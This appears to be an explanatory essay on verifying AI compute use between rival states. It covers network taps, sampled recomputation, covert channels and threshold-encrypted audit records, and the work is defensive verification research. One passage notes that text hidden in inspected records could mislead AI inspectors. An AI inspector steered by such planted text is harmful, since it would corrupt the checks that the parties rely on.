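Snapshots depend on the suspect chip's own firmware. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* avoids this by collecting the evidence from network cables. The paper is a 2026 working draft by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and it invites corrections. Cankaya thinks rival states will not manage to build a complex chip that both trust. One reason the draft gives is that researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which even an electron microscope could hardly detect.

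The design has a part that runs all the time and a part that runs only when the verifying party asks for a check. The permanent part works like this:

1. Requests enter a monitored group of servers through a cable, and answers leave the same way. A network tap, a device that copies whatever passes through the cable, receives all of it.
2. The tap hashes the contents in groups of packets. It consists of simple fixed circuits that cannot interpret the contents, which leaves a hacker little to attack.
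3. The hashes leave over an optical fibre. A glass splitter sends the same light to both parties, and each stores the hashes and notes when they arrived.
4. The owner recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The owner stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.

After a flag, the verifying party challenges an interval, such as the two nights in the opening case:

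1. It sends the hashes from that interval through a one-way link into a secure evaluation environment, an isolated computer that examines secret records and releases only an answer agreed in advance.
2. The owner feeds in the original traffic, the manifest, and the technical details needed to repeat the work.
3. The environment reassembles the files from the packets and checks them against the hashes and the manifest.
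4. It repeats the computation and compares the result with the recorded output.
5. It tests the work against the rules, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
6. It releases an answer, and both parties receive the same copy. If all is well, this could be just the list of hashes checked. Otherwise it could point to the hashes of the suspicious records.

The environment is on the owner's site, so the records never leave the building, even in encrypted form. It contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifying party and one by a third party. Each runs the whole check separately, and no answer leaves unless they all agree. The clusters need different hardware and software, because comparing their answers would not reveal a flaw they all shared.

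Repeating AI work at speed requires accelerators, which are too complex to trust. Cankaya therefore has a much simpler computer supervise each one. The supervisor gives the accelerator the recorded inputs but withholds the recorded output, so even a sabotaged accelerator can match that output only by doing the calculation correctly.

The biggest risk to the owner comes from letting the verifying party's own machines handle the owner's unencrypted records. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter here. A machine can signal one bit each time it deliberately causes a fault, in addition to the information that repeated answers reveal.

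Some rules also require judgement. A program can easily check whether a model is on a list, but deciding whether a conversation helped with a cyberattack is much harder. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for such decisions, but notes that someone could hide text in the records to mislead them.

### What exists of the tap

The tap has the most detailed public design of these parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway for every cable between a cluster and the outside world, placed just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic.

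The gateway also removes places where an owner could hide data in network traffic. Every packet has a header with fields that the sender can fill fairly freely, such as port numbers and padding, and an owner could use them to smuggle out the results of secret work. The gateway overwrites these fields, using random numbers where necessary. If one party chose those numbers, it could send messages through them, so each party's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.

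The parties have to agree on how many packets go into one hash. If each hash covers one packet containing a single token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models write), the verifying party can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and identify each one by its matching hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one very fast machine could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in a packet, or hashing something like 100 packets together. But if one hash covered a whole month of packets, checking any of them would mean recomputing the month's work.

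The gateway was still a design in June 2026. The paper says that the setup needs empirical testing, and a software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of a single 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have built header-scrubbing devices that work at full speed, and stock exchanges already use similar taps, so a demonstration seems feasible. It would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, according to the paper. The paper leaves recomputation, checking against the rules and guarding the site to others.

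### How many records to check

Recomputing everything would require about as much computing power as the data centre itself, so the verifying party checks a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, one random challenge misses the false ones with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* challenges all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

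If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 random challenges have a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. With 1,000 challenges, the chance is 63%. The chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,000 challenges work as well for ten billion records as for ten million. These figures assume that the check recognises every false record it examines. If it recognised only half, 3,000 challenges would have about a 78% chance of catching at least one.

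Random sampling works against large-scale cheating but is nearly useless for finding one misused chip. In a group of 4,000 chips, two nights on one chip are about 1/730,000 of the total chip time in a year. If the records from those two nights were the only false ones, 3,000 random challenges would have a 0.4% chance of hitting one. A flag lets the verifying party limit its challenges to those nights. If half of the records from them are false, ten random challenges would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing every false record.

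### How much the owner has to store

A compact log of what a chip did takes up surprisingly little space. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and that a kilobyte (KB) is enough to describe each. The estimate belongs to their discussion of how to check declared computations, not to the black box, but a black box that logged kernels would probably need something similar:

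10 KB per second × 86,400 seconds = 864 MB per day.

That is about 315 GB a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. One snapshot of the 62.5 GB of weights in the earlier example takes as much space as 72 days of kernel descriptions. The table compares their size with that of other records. The traffic figure uses Cankaya and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic assumptions about a busy chip answering users.

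| Record | Assumption | Volume per chip per day |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel descriptions | 10 a second, 1 KB each | 0.86 GB |
| Snapshots every ten days | 62.5 GB each | 6.25 GB |
| Outgoing traffic | 2,000 tokens a second, 200 bytes each | 34.6 GB |
| Snapshots every hour | 62.5 GB each | 1,500 GB |

Even storing the traffic is affordable. Traffic from 100,000 chips comes to 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion GB) a year, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Hourly snapshots would be much harder to afford, although they would almost certainly catch a chip that someone misused for two nights. The kernel descriptions are cheap to store because they leave out the weights and the data. They could show that a chip did the kind of arithmetic that training involves, but not which model it trained.

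### Lost and withheld records

Only the owner holds the records, and it could lose them. In Cankaya's design, an owner who cannot produce a record that matches its hash fails the challenge. This is harsh, since disks do break, but a more forgiving rule would be easy to abuse. If an owner with 4,000 chips could lose 0.1% of its records without consequences, it could "lose" all the records for four chips for the whole year. Storage is cheap enough for the owner to keep several copies. The agreement could also require owners to report a loss as soon as they notice it, which would make a record that disappears only after a challenge much more suspicious.

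None of this helps if the owner refuses to cooperate. The verifying party could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, but it would still not know what the chip did. Encrypting a copy of each record to a joint panel in advance would take away the owner's ability to refuse.

### Results that do not reproduce

Honestly reported work may also fail the check, because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. For example, a machine that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 up to 101. AI chips split long sums in different ways depending on the software and on how many requests they process together. A tiny difference can make a language model choose a different word, and the rest of the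 answer then changes too.

Cankaya argues that a chip's calculations can be repeated exactly if its owner logs the type of chip, the exact weights, the division of work between chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment when a model is answering users. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a small model with four billion weights, using software that imitates the original chip's rounding, but describes it as an unoptimised proof of concept. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes a leading model's calculations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

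Training is harder to check. Shavit expected even two runs of the same training steps to drift apart gradually, so the method accepts results that differ by up to a distance ε.

Any such tolerance lets a dishonest owner hide some data in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past an inexact check. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the owner controls every answer, but the researchers consider it by far the largest remaining leak.

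A recomputation can fail because the owner lied about the work, entered the wrong software version, or had a faulty chip, and the mismatch alone doesn't show the cause. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on investigative steps that end in a finding of error or malice, but the draft doesn't specify those steps. This is a serious gap for a forensic examination, since a guilty owner will naturally blame a fault.

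### Work that never passed the tap

A gateway at the edge of a cluster detects only data entering or leaving it. The chips in a secret training run exchange data inside the cluster, so the gateway would detect nothing until somebody tried to take the results out. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limit and aim to stop the results from leaving undetected.

The results could leave by another route, such as an extra cable, radio or a faint signal on the power line, so the design also needs guards, sensors and wiring inspections. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, so its owner could not secretly move it elsewhere. A short answer from a secret military planning program would still leak in seconds.

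Cankaya proposes two further checks on work inside the cluster. The verifying party can compare the declared jobs with what the hardware could have done in the time, and ask what the remaining capacity was used for. It can also fill a machine's memory with random data and demand random pieces of it back within a time limit. If the machine returns the right data in time, it had no room for a hidden job at that moment. The memory test can't show what ran during the two nights before the flag, though, and no network tap would help with a data centre that the owner never declared.

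### From a cluster to one chip

Hashed traffic is also difficult to tie to a particular chip, because the gateway covers a whole cluster, which may contain 100,000 accelerators. Cankaya's draft allows smaller units of a few hundred for chips that answer users. Training runs would require either larger units or taps on the links inside the cluster, which are much faster and more expensive to monitor.

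Suppose the flagged chip belongs to a unit of 256 chips. The evaluation environment recomputes all the traffic from the two nights and finds that the declared jobs fully explain it. The owner has told the truth about those jobs, but the flagged chip may have done something else. The manifest may list which chips ran each job, but that list is only the owner's claim. Comparing the jobs with the unit's capacity would expose one misused chip only if the comparison were accurate to within 1/256, or about 0.4%, and ordinary idle time could easily account for a gap that small.

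A signature from the chip's device key ties a snapshot to that chip. But the flagged chip in the opening case was running undeclared firmware, which may have stopped taking snapshots or copied the wrong part of the memory. The verifying party therefore has to choose between traffic records that it can trust but cannot match to a chip, and snapshots that are only as reliable as the firmware that took them.

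Snapshots and the owner's claims about past workloads are more useful together. If the owner claims that the chip held certain layers of a declared model at two in the morning, the environment can compare those layers with a snapshot from that moment. A match would be strong evidence for the owner's claim, but with only one snapshot every ten days, there would usually be none from the right time.

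In the opening case, recomputing the traffic would probably not distinguish a stress test from a secret training run whose results are still inside, because both send almost nothing through the tap. The investigator could learn more from the power readings in the tamper log and the counters on the network card.

### Could a proof replace recomputation?

A zero-knowledge proof would let the owner skip the evaluation environment and keep the records off the verifying party's machines. This cryptographic method convinces someone that a public calculation *C*, applied to a public input *x* and a secret *w*, gives the result *y*, without revealing anything about *w* beyond what *x* and *y* already imply. The owner could prove, for instance, that it knows weights that match a lodged hash and produce the recorded answer from the recorded question.

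The obstacle has always been the computing time that proofs require. Cankaya cites a 2024 system, zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 accelerator to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 28 such chips could produce 3,000 proofs in a day, and a large data centre could easily spare that many. Proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size, so if the trend holds that far beyond the sizes tested, producing 3,000 proofs in a day for a model 100 times larger would take about 280 chips.

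Accuracy is therefore now a bigger objection to sampling a model's answers in this way than the amount of computation required. The proofs work with whole numbers, while accelerators round fractions as described above, so the proven output can differ slightly from the real one and fail to match the hashed traffic. Nobody has yet shown how to reproduce the rounding efficiently inside a proof. The standard systems also require the owner to publish the model's structure, such as the number of layers, which many developers keep secret. Researchers have found a way to hide it, but so far only for convolutional networks, which are used mainly on images.

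Proofs of training are further from practical use. Shavit judged in 2023 that such proofs could not efficiently cover long training runs for models with billions of weights, and Ansari still ranked them among the least mature mechanisms in a 2026 review. For now, an owner accused of secret training would have to bring its records to an evaluation environment or leave the accusation unanswered.

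## How does an audit record that only a joint panel can decrypt work?

Escrow prevents a chip's owner from losing or withholding its records. Equipment beside the chip encrypts each record as the chip works and sends the encrypted copy, the ciphertext, to a store that the owner does not control. A joint panel holds the decryption key in pieces, and a set number of its members must act together before anyone can read the record. If monitoring later flags the chip, the verifying party applies to the panel and does not need the owner's permission.

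An audit record that only a joint panel can decrypt gives the owner some assurance that a rival cannot read it alone. Nobody appears to have built such a system for AI chips, but the underlying cryptography is decades old. Online elections use it so that officials can decrypt the total together, but no single official can read a ballot.

### Splitting a secret

Suppose eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* uses this puzzle to introduce a method that gives each person a single number instead.

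The method relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. Take 7 as the secret and choose a random slope, say 5. This gives the line f(*x*) = 7 + 5*x*. All the sums are modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three holders receive the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 12
- f(2) = 17, which leaves 0
- f(3) = 22, which leaves 5

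Any two holders can trace the line back to *x* = 0, where its value is the secret. Holders 1 and 2 see the line go from 12 to 0, a slope of −12, which is the same as 5 modulo 17. One step back from 12 is 12 − 5 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 also find a slope of 5, and two steps back from 0 is −10, which is the same as 7 modulo 17. Holders 1 and 3 see a change of −7, or 10 modulo 17, over two steps, so they get the same slope of 5 and the same secret.

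A single holder learns nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through 12, but a secret of 0 would fit a slope of 12, a secret of 1 would fit a slope of 11, and so on through all 17 equally likely possibilities. No amount of computing power can narrow them down. A panel that needs three members to agree uses a parabola instead of a line, and larger thresholds require curves of higher degree. Real systems use a modulus with nearly 80 digits.

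### Decrypting without assembling the key

In threshold decryption, each holder uses its key share on one ciphertext and hands over only the result. If the holders pooled their shares instead, whoever combined them would have the whole key and could open every record in the store.

The same small numbers can show how, using a standard method called ElGamal encryption. The sums on ciphertexts are modulo 103, and the starting number is 8, whose powers repeat every 17 steps. With 7 as the secret key, the public key is 8⁷ = 72. To encrypt the number 20, the chip picks a random number, say 4, and computes:

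- *A* = 8⁴ = 79
- mask = 72⁴ = 23
- *B* = 20 × 23 = 48

It sends *A* and *B* and erases the random number. Anyone who had the secret key could compute *A*⁷, which is also 23, and divide *B* by it to recover 20.

The panel can decrypt the record without anyone computing the key, 7. Holder 1, whose share is 12, computes *A*¹² = 34. Holder 2, whose share is 0, computes *A*⁰ = 1. On a straight line, f(0) = 2f(1) − f(2), and because the shares are now exponents, doubling becomes squaring and subtracting becomes dividing. The mask is therefore 34² ÷ 1 = 23, and dividing 48 by the mask gives 20. With numbers this small, anyone could work out holder 1's share from 34, but at full size no ordinary computer could do so in a realistic time.

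A holder might submit a wrong result, by mistake or to sabotage the investigation. *Verifiable Decryption*, a chapter in the specification of the election software ElectionGuard, therefore requires a proof with each partial decryption. When the panel is set up, holder 1 publishes 8¹² = 81. It later has to prove that the exponent that turns 8 into 81 also turns 79 into 34, without revealing it. In general, a holder with share *s*, public number *h* = *g*ˢ and partial decryption *D* = *A*ˢ picks a random *u* and publishes *g*ᵘ and *A*ᵘ. A hash of these values gives an unpredictable number *c*, and the holder answers with *v* = *u* + *cs*. Anyone can then check that

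*g*ᵛ = *g*ᵘ*h*ᶜ and *A*ᵛ = *A*ᵘ*D*ᶜ.

A holder who used the wrong share would almost certainly fail the second test.

Whoever chose the 7 and handed out the shares would still know the key. The holders can do without this dealer if each chooses its own line, for example 3 + *x*, 2 + 3*x* and 2 + *x*. Each holder sends the other two the values of its line at their points, then adds the values it receives to its own. Holder 1 gets 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the others get 0 and 5 as before. The three lines add up to 7 + 5*x*, but nobody has seen that line. To make the public key, the holders publish 8³, 8² and 8² and multiply them to get 72. In ElectionGuard's *Key Ceremony*, each holder must also prove that it knows the secret behind the number it published. Otherwise the last holder to publish could choose a number that cancelled out the others and left it in sole control of the key.

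The panel can also lose the key. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul a 2025 election because decryption required all three trustees and one had lost his key. The association then adopted a two-out-of-three rule, according to Turner, writing for the news site Digit. If an AI panel made the same mistake, the evidence would be lost as completely as if a guilty owner had destroyed it.

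Threshold cryptography also still lacks official approval. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited designers to submit schemes to NIST, the American standards institute. The process was still in its preview phase that autumn, when NIST scheduled 24 talks on possible submissions.

### The life of one record

Suppose each record covers one chip for one hour and contains its power readings and short descriptions of the programs it ran. In the opening case, the record for 2 to 3 a.m. on the first suspicious night would go through these steps:

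1. At 2:00 a recording device next to the chip generates a fresh random key for this chip and this hour.
2. It encrypts the hour's data with that key, using an ordinary fast cipher.
3. At 3:00 it encrypts the key itself to the panel and erases its own copy. It then signs a package containing the chip's identity, the hour, the hash of the original record, the ciphertext and the encrypted key.
4. The package goes to the store, which confirms that it has arrived.
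5. Ten days later monitoring flags the chip. The verifying party sends the panel a signed request that names the chip, the hours and the grounds.
6. Each holder checks the request against the agreement. Those who approve it compute a partial decryption of the hour's key and attach a proof.
7. Once enough of them have done so, a computer checks the proofs, recovers the hour's key, decrypts the record and compares its hash with the signed one.

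Because each chip uses a new key every hour, examining two eight-hour nights takes 16 keys, which decrypt nothing else. With a single key for the whole chip, the same request would have exposed its entire history. Hourly keys need little storage. A data centre with 4,000 chips would produce 96,000 encrypted keys a day, or about 35 million a year. At a kilobyte each, including the signature, they would take up 35 GB, so changing keys every ten minutes would also be practical.

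The store also reveals missing records much earlier than an investigator would notice them. If the 3:00 package does not arrive, someone can ask about it the same night, while the device is still there to inspect.

The holders should reject any encrypted key unless the device's signature covers both the key and its label. Otherwise, a dishonest verifying party could submit the encrypted key from an hour it has no right to see under the label of an approved hour. In simple ElGamal, it could also disguise the ciphertext. If it doubled *B* in the example from 48 to 96, the panel would get 40, and the verifying party could halve that to recover the original value.

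### Where the decryption happens

In the simplest arrangement, the holders send their partial decryptions to the verifying party, which combines them and reads the record. Other states can repeat the last steps and confirm the result, so nobody has to trust a machine to judge the record. But the verifying party then keeps the contents permanently. An owner might accept this for a tamper log or two nights of power readings, but probably not for a snapshot of its model's weights.

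The holders can instead encrypt their partial decryptions so that only a secure evaluation environment can combine them and decrypt the record. If someone compromised that computer, it could still leak only the hours that the panel approved, because it never holds the panel's full key.

| | Decryption in the open | Decryption in an evaluation environment |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifying party receives | The whole record | An answer agreed in advance |
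| Who can repeat the check | Anyone with the record | Only the parties' machines inside |
| Main risk to the owner | The verifying party keeps a copy | A fault or hidden leak in the machines |
| Suitable records | Tamper logs, power readings | Snapshots, traffic, user data |

Under both arrangements, recomputation still requires weights and software that the owner could refuse to supply. Even without them, the compact records would probably show whether the chip in the opening case ran a stress test or trained all night.

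### Does the ciphertext contain the true record?

Escrow is useless if the owner can fill the store with encrypted nonsense. The United States government had this problem with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones and computers that it announced in 1993. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the chip worked and how Blaze bypassed its escrow.

Each Clipper chip had its own secret unit key, and two government agencies each held one share of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, the call's key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum. Police with a warrant would give the serial number to both agencies, combine the two shares into the unit key, and decrypt the call's key. To stop people from leaving out the field, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one.

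But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the field really contained the key for the call. It could test only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so Blaze could have a computer try one field after another until the chip accepted one. The conversation then had the full protection of the government's cipher, and the police could not use the field to get the key. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, attacked Clipper and other escrow designs of the time.

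A longer checksum would have made Blaze's search impractical. Verifiable encryption gives a stronger guarantee because the sender proves what a ciphertext contains without revealing the key that opens it. ElectionGuard includes proofs of this type. The sender knows the random number used to make the ciphertext, which was 4 in the example above, and can prove that the same exponent turns 8 into *A* and the public key into *B* ÷ 20, so the ciphertext must contain 20. Related proofs keep the content secret and show only that it matches an earlier commitment.

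Such a proof takes little computation for a short key but a lot for the gigabytes that the key encrypts, so the parties could use spot checks for the data. Each week the panel would open a few randomly chosen packages inside the evaluation environment, which would test whether each one decrypts to a record with the signed hash. If 5% of the packages contained nonsense, 100 checks would have a 0.6% chance of finding none of them.

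An owner who invents a record, submits its hash and then encrypts it correctly would pass all of these tests. The usual solution is for the device that makes the measurement to encrypt and sign it before the owner can change anything. The record is then as trustworthy as the device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that secure audit trails for AI models still lack a way to ensure the integrity of all the hardware, firmware and software they rely on.

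If the chip's own firmware is in doubt, as in the opening case, a separate recorder or the network tap could encrypt the records instead. Petrie and Aarne describe encryption hardware as common in modern network cards, which carry up to 800 gigabits per second, so speed should not be the main obstacle. It would be harder to convince the owner that no stolen data is hidden in the ciphertext, which looks like random noise. The owner can check a tap's hashes by recomputing them, but could recompute the ciphertext only if the device shared the random numbers it used. Sharing them would not reveal anything new, because the records are the owner's own.

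### The case against escrow

The best-known criticism of escrow is *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a report by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze. They wrote it in response to American and British officials who wanted guaranteed police access to encrypted messages and phones.

Their first objection is that attackers would go to great lengths to steal the keys. If investigators want to be able to look back over a year of data, stolen keys could expose that whole year. Intruders have exploited official access before. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the interception functions built into a telephone switch. When the National Security Agency tested switches built to meet wiretapping rules, it found security problems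 in every one. A panel key for a leading AI developer's records would attract at least as much attention from intruders.

Escrow also makes a stolen key more damaging. Modern systems use a new key for each exchange and delete it immediately, so a later theft doesn't expose earlier exchanges. In an escrow system, one long-lived key can decrypt everything ever encrypted to it. A rival that obtained the ciphertext could keep it for decades and wait for the panel's key to leak or for a computer that can break the encryption. Model weights go out of date fairly quickly, but military plans and medical records may still be sensitive in thirty years. Cankaya's design avoids this risk by keeping even encrypted records on the owner's site.

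Abelson and colleagues add that disclosing a key can make forgery possible, because the usual forms of encryption use the same key to keep a message secret and to show that nobody has changed it. This is easy to deal with here because the recording device signs the ciphertext long before anyone decrypts it.

Some of the other objections apply less to flagged chips than to telephones. The police wanted access quickly, which according to Abelson and colleagues made it impractical to keep keys offline or divide them among several holders, the normal precautions for such valuable keys. A forensic examination can wait a week for a panel to meet. The police also wanted access for thousands of agencies, usually in secret, whereas the owner of a flagged chip would know about every request.

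Clipper failed partly for economic reasons that don't apply here. Blaze points out that Clipper forced people to buy special hardware for something that software was beginning to do almost for free. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data users send to an AI model would add roughly 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it.

A state that wants to inspect a rival's data centre needs escrow more than the police did. Blaze cites an official report on 3,194 American wiretaps in a single year, in which investigators encountered encryption six times and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could usually find the unencrypted text or the keys on a computer they could legally access, an alternative the inspecting state doesn't have.

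### Making the store less dangerous

Baker and colleagues discuss how a company could store sensitive data for verification, such as medical data and classified intelligence. One option is to delete the data quickly, perhaps after a few days, if no check has found a discrepancy. That suits routine checks better than investigations. If chips check in once a month, a company that keeps records for a week will have deleted most of them before it discovers a firmware mismatch. For forensic purposes, it would be better to keep records somewhat longer than the longest gap between check-ins and suspend deletion for any flagged chip.

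The owner will want proof that the records were deleted, but nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists. The panel can instead make a new key every month and erase the old key's shares when that month's records expire. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the old key can't be reconstructed once two of the three holders have really erased their shares. Any remaining ciphertext is then unreadable unless someone breaks the encryption.

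Baker and colleagues also suggest storing only a small sample of the records, which the verifying party picks blindly from a list of hashes. This protects the owner well but is poor at catching one misused chip. If the store kept 1% of the hourly records, it would have about a 15% chance of holding any of the 16 from the two suspicious nights. They also suggest letting customers who send data to a model keep their own logs, but customers can lose or withhold records just as owners can.

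If the shares stay the same for years, a thief has time to steal them one by one. The holders can prevent this by regularly changing the shares without changing the key. They add a random line that equals zero at *x* = 0, such as 4*x*. The shares 12, 0 and 5 become 16, 8 and 0, and any two of these still give 7. A thief who had stolen the old 12 and then got the new 8 would calculate 2 × 12 − 8 = 16 instead of 7. In practice, each holder contributes its own line so that nobody knows the total change. Everyone must also erase their old shares.

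Refreshing the shares does not protect against a future quantum computer, which could break the public-key encryption by working out the panel's secret key from its public key, without any shares. Secret sharing is safe against any computer, and the fast ciphers that encrypt the records are probably safe too if their keys are long enough. Quantum-resistant public-key encryption exists, but threshold versions of it are less mature. Brandão and Peralta list post-quantum cryptography among the subjects of the NIST call.

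The recording device could avoid needing a threshold version by splitting each hour's key with Shamir's method and encrypting one share to each holder with ordinary quantum-resistant encryption. The holders would decrypt their shares and pool them, which is harmless because they reassemble only that hour's key. The drawback is that the panel's membership is fixed when the device encrypts the record. If a holder later left, someone would have to replace its share of every stored key, and refreshing the shares would be just as laborious.

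Even good encryption may not persuade an owner to let a rival hold the ciphertext. Baker and colleagues also mention keeping encrypted data in a physically secure data centre in the data owner's own jurisdiction. For a flagged chip, this could be a locked room on the owner's site with seals and cameras from both sides. The verifying party would keep only hashes of the ciphertext, so it would have no ciphertext to break later. The owner could still destroy the room's contents, and the evidence would be lost, but the destruction would be noticed and would look much worse than losing a disk.

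The parties can store different parts of the record in different places. Short descriptions of the programs on 4,000 chips, at 10 KB per second each, come to 320 megabits per second, which an ordinary network connection can carry to a store abroad. A leak of these descriptions in twenty years would do limited harm. Snapshots and traffic are far more sensitive and would probably be better kept in the sealed room.

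## Who should hold the decryption keys?

Threshold decryption works the same way no matter who holds the key shares. How well a joint panel protects the owner's secrets depends on the holders' motives and on how many of them must agree to decrypt.

### The candidates

Giving the inspected party a share of the decryption key does not endanger secrecy, because most of the secrets in the records are its own and it has no reason to leak them. But the share may end the investigation, because a guilty owner will nearly always refuse to use it. An innocent owner will often want the panel to read the records quickly, but it might also refuse, for example because the chip was doing permitted military work on the nights in question. The agreement also has to specify who counts as the inspected party, because a cloud company might want to clear its name while the ministry whose work it was hosting wants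 the records to stay sealed.

The requesting state wants to open the record whether its suspicion is genuine or a pretext, and it gains the most from keeping a copy. If any three of five holders can decrypt and the requesting state is one of them, it has to persuade only two of the other four. Even if the panel forbade states to vote on their own requests, a state could still secretly use its share.

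Using a separate key for each inspected state would be safer. Chinese chips would encrypt their records to a panel with no American key holders, and vice versa. The requesting state would lose little, because it could still make requests and has little need to block its own.

The main reason to include neutral states is that they usually care least about the answer. But a small state that buys its AI chips from one of the two powers, or depends on it for trade or defence, could come under pressure to agree or to refuse. Choosing a country for a neutral laboratory raises similar doubts. If the small state has its own AI developers, it could also profit from seeing the records. Its agencies may also be less able to protect a key share from a large intelligence service.

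In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the treaty-focused part of the flexHEG proposal, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that smaller states could approve firmware as one bloc. A bloc could also hold a key share, and it would probably be harder to pressure than any one of its members.

An international secretariat would have permanent staff and secure premises. Its leaders would want to open enough records to show that the regime works, but they might hesitate to offend a state that pays much of the budget. Intelligence services would certainly try to recruit its employees. The secretariat should hold at most one of the five shares. If it held all five, even in separate offices, an intruder would need to penetrate only one organisation, and one director could order every office to cooperate.

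The chip maker is a poor choice of key holder. Customers would dislike a supplier that helps to open their records, and the maker would learn what they run. It also has to obey the courts and ministries of its home country. In some investigations, it would have something to hide. If the undeclared firmware in the opening case exploited a flaw in the chip, for example, the maker might prefer the records to stay closed. Because it understands the records better than most, it can still advise the panel without holding a share of the key.

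### How many holders must agree

Suppose *n* holders have one share each and any *k* of them can decrypt a record. Reading a record in secret then takes *k* colluders. Blocking a request takes *n* − *k* + 1 holders, because the remaining *k* − 1 are too few to decrypt the record. (Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as *n* − *k* in their discussion of votes on firmware, but that would leave exactly *k* votes, which is enough.) The two numbers add to *n* + 1, so raising *k* makes secret reading harder and blocking easier.

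The table shows this calculation for five holders, assuming that each holder is unavailable 10% of the time and that a thief has a 10% chance of stealing each share. Absences are assumed to be independent of one another, as are thefts.

| Rule | Holders needed to read | Holders needed to block | Chance that enough are available | Chance that a thief gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 99% | 0.9% |
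| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 92% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 59% | 0.001% |

For the 3-of-5 rule, the chance that at least three holders are available is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

If each holder is independently available 90% of the time, a 5-of-5 panel can assemble all its shares with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so about two attempts in five would fail even if nobody objected. If a holder is travelling, the panel can try again the next week. If a holder has permanently lost its share, the panel can never decrypt anything again. The International Association for Cryptologic Research could not decrypt its election results for this reason.

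A bigger panel improves both figures. Under a 5-of-9 rule, any five holders can read the data and any five can block access. Enough holders are available 99.9% of the time, and the thief's chance of success is about 0.09%. But these figures hold only if the holders are independent, and it may be difficult to find nine governments that make such decisions independently of Washington and Beijing.

Alliances change the results a great deal. Suppose that two of five holders usually side with the owner, two side with the requesting state and one is neutral. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the neutral holder decides every disputed case, so the requesting state needs to bribe or hack only that holder. Under the 4-of-5 rule, either pair of allies can block, and the panel opens a record only if at least one of the owner's allies agrees. The parties should count how many independent decisions a rule requires,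 which may be far fewer than the number of shares.

### Should the owner have a veto?

The best argument for a veto is that opening a record is irreversible. If the owner wrongly refuses, the panel can ask again or apply pressure, but nobody can make a rival forget what it has read. A veto also protects the owner if all the other holders collude. Aarne and Petrie worry about such collusion in systems where states vote on the rules that chips enforce, since a majority could, for instance, force a leading AI state to share its technology. They expect major states to negotiate an effective veto. States would probably insist at least as strongly on a veto over their own secret records.

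The objection to an owner veto is that a guilty owner will use it exactly when the records matter. The veto would let the owner withhold the records, which escrow was meant to prevent, although the owner still could not destroy or rewrite them. A veto is also a deliberate act, unlike a missing disk, which might be an accident. An owner could pretend to have lost its key share, so the agreement should let owners keep backups and treat a lost share as a refusal.

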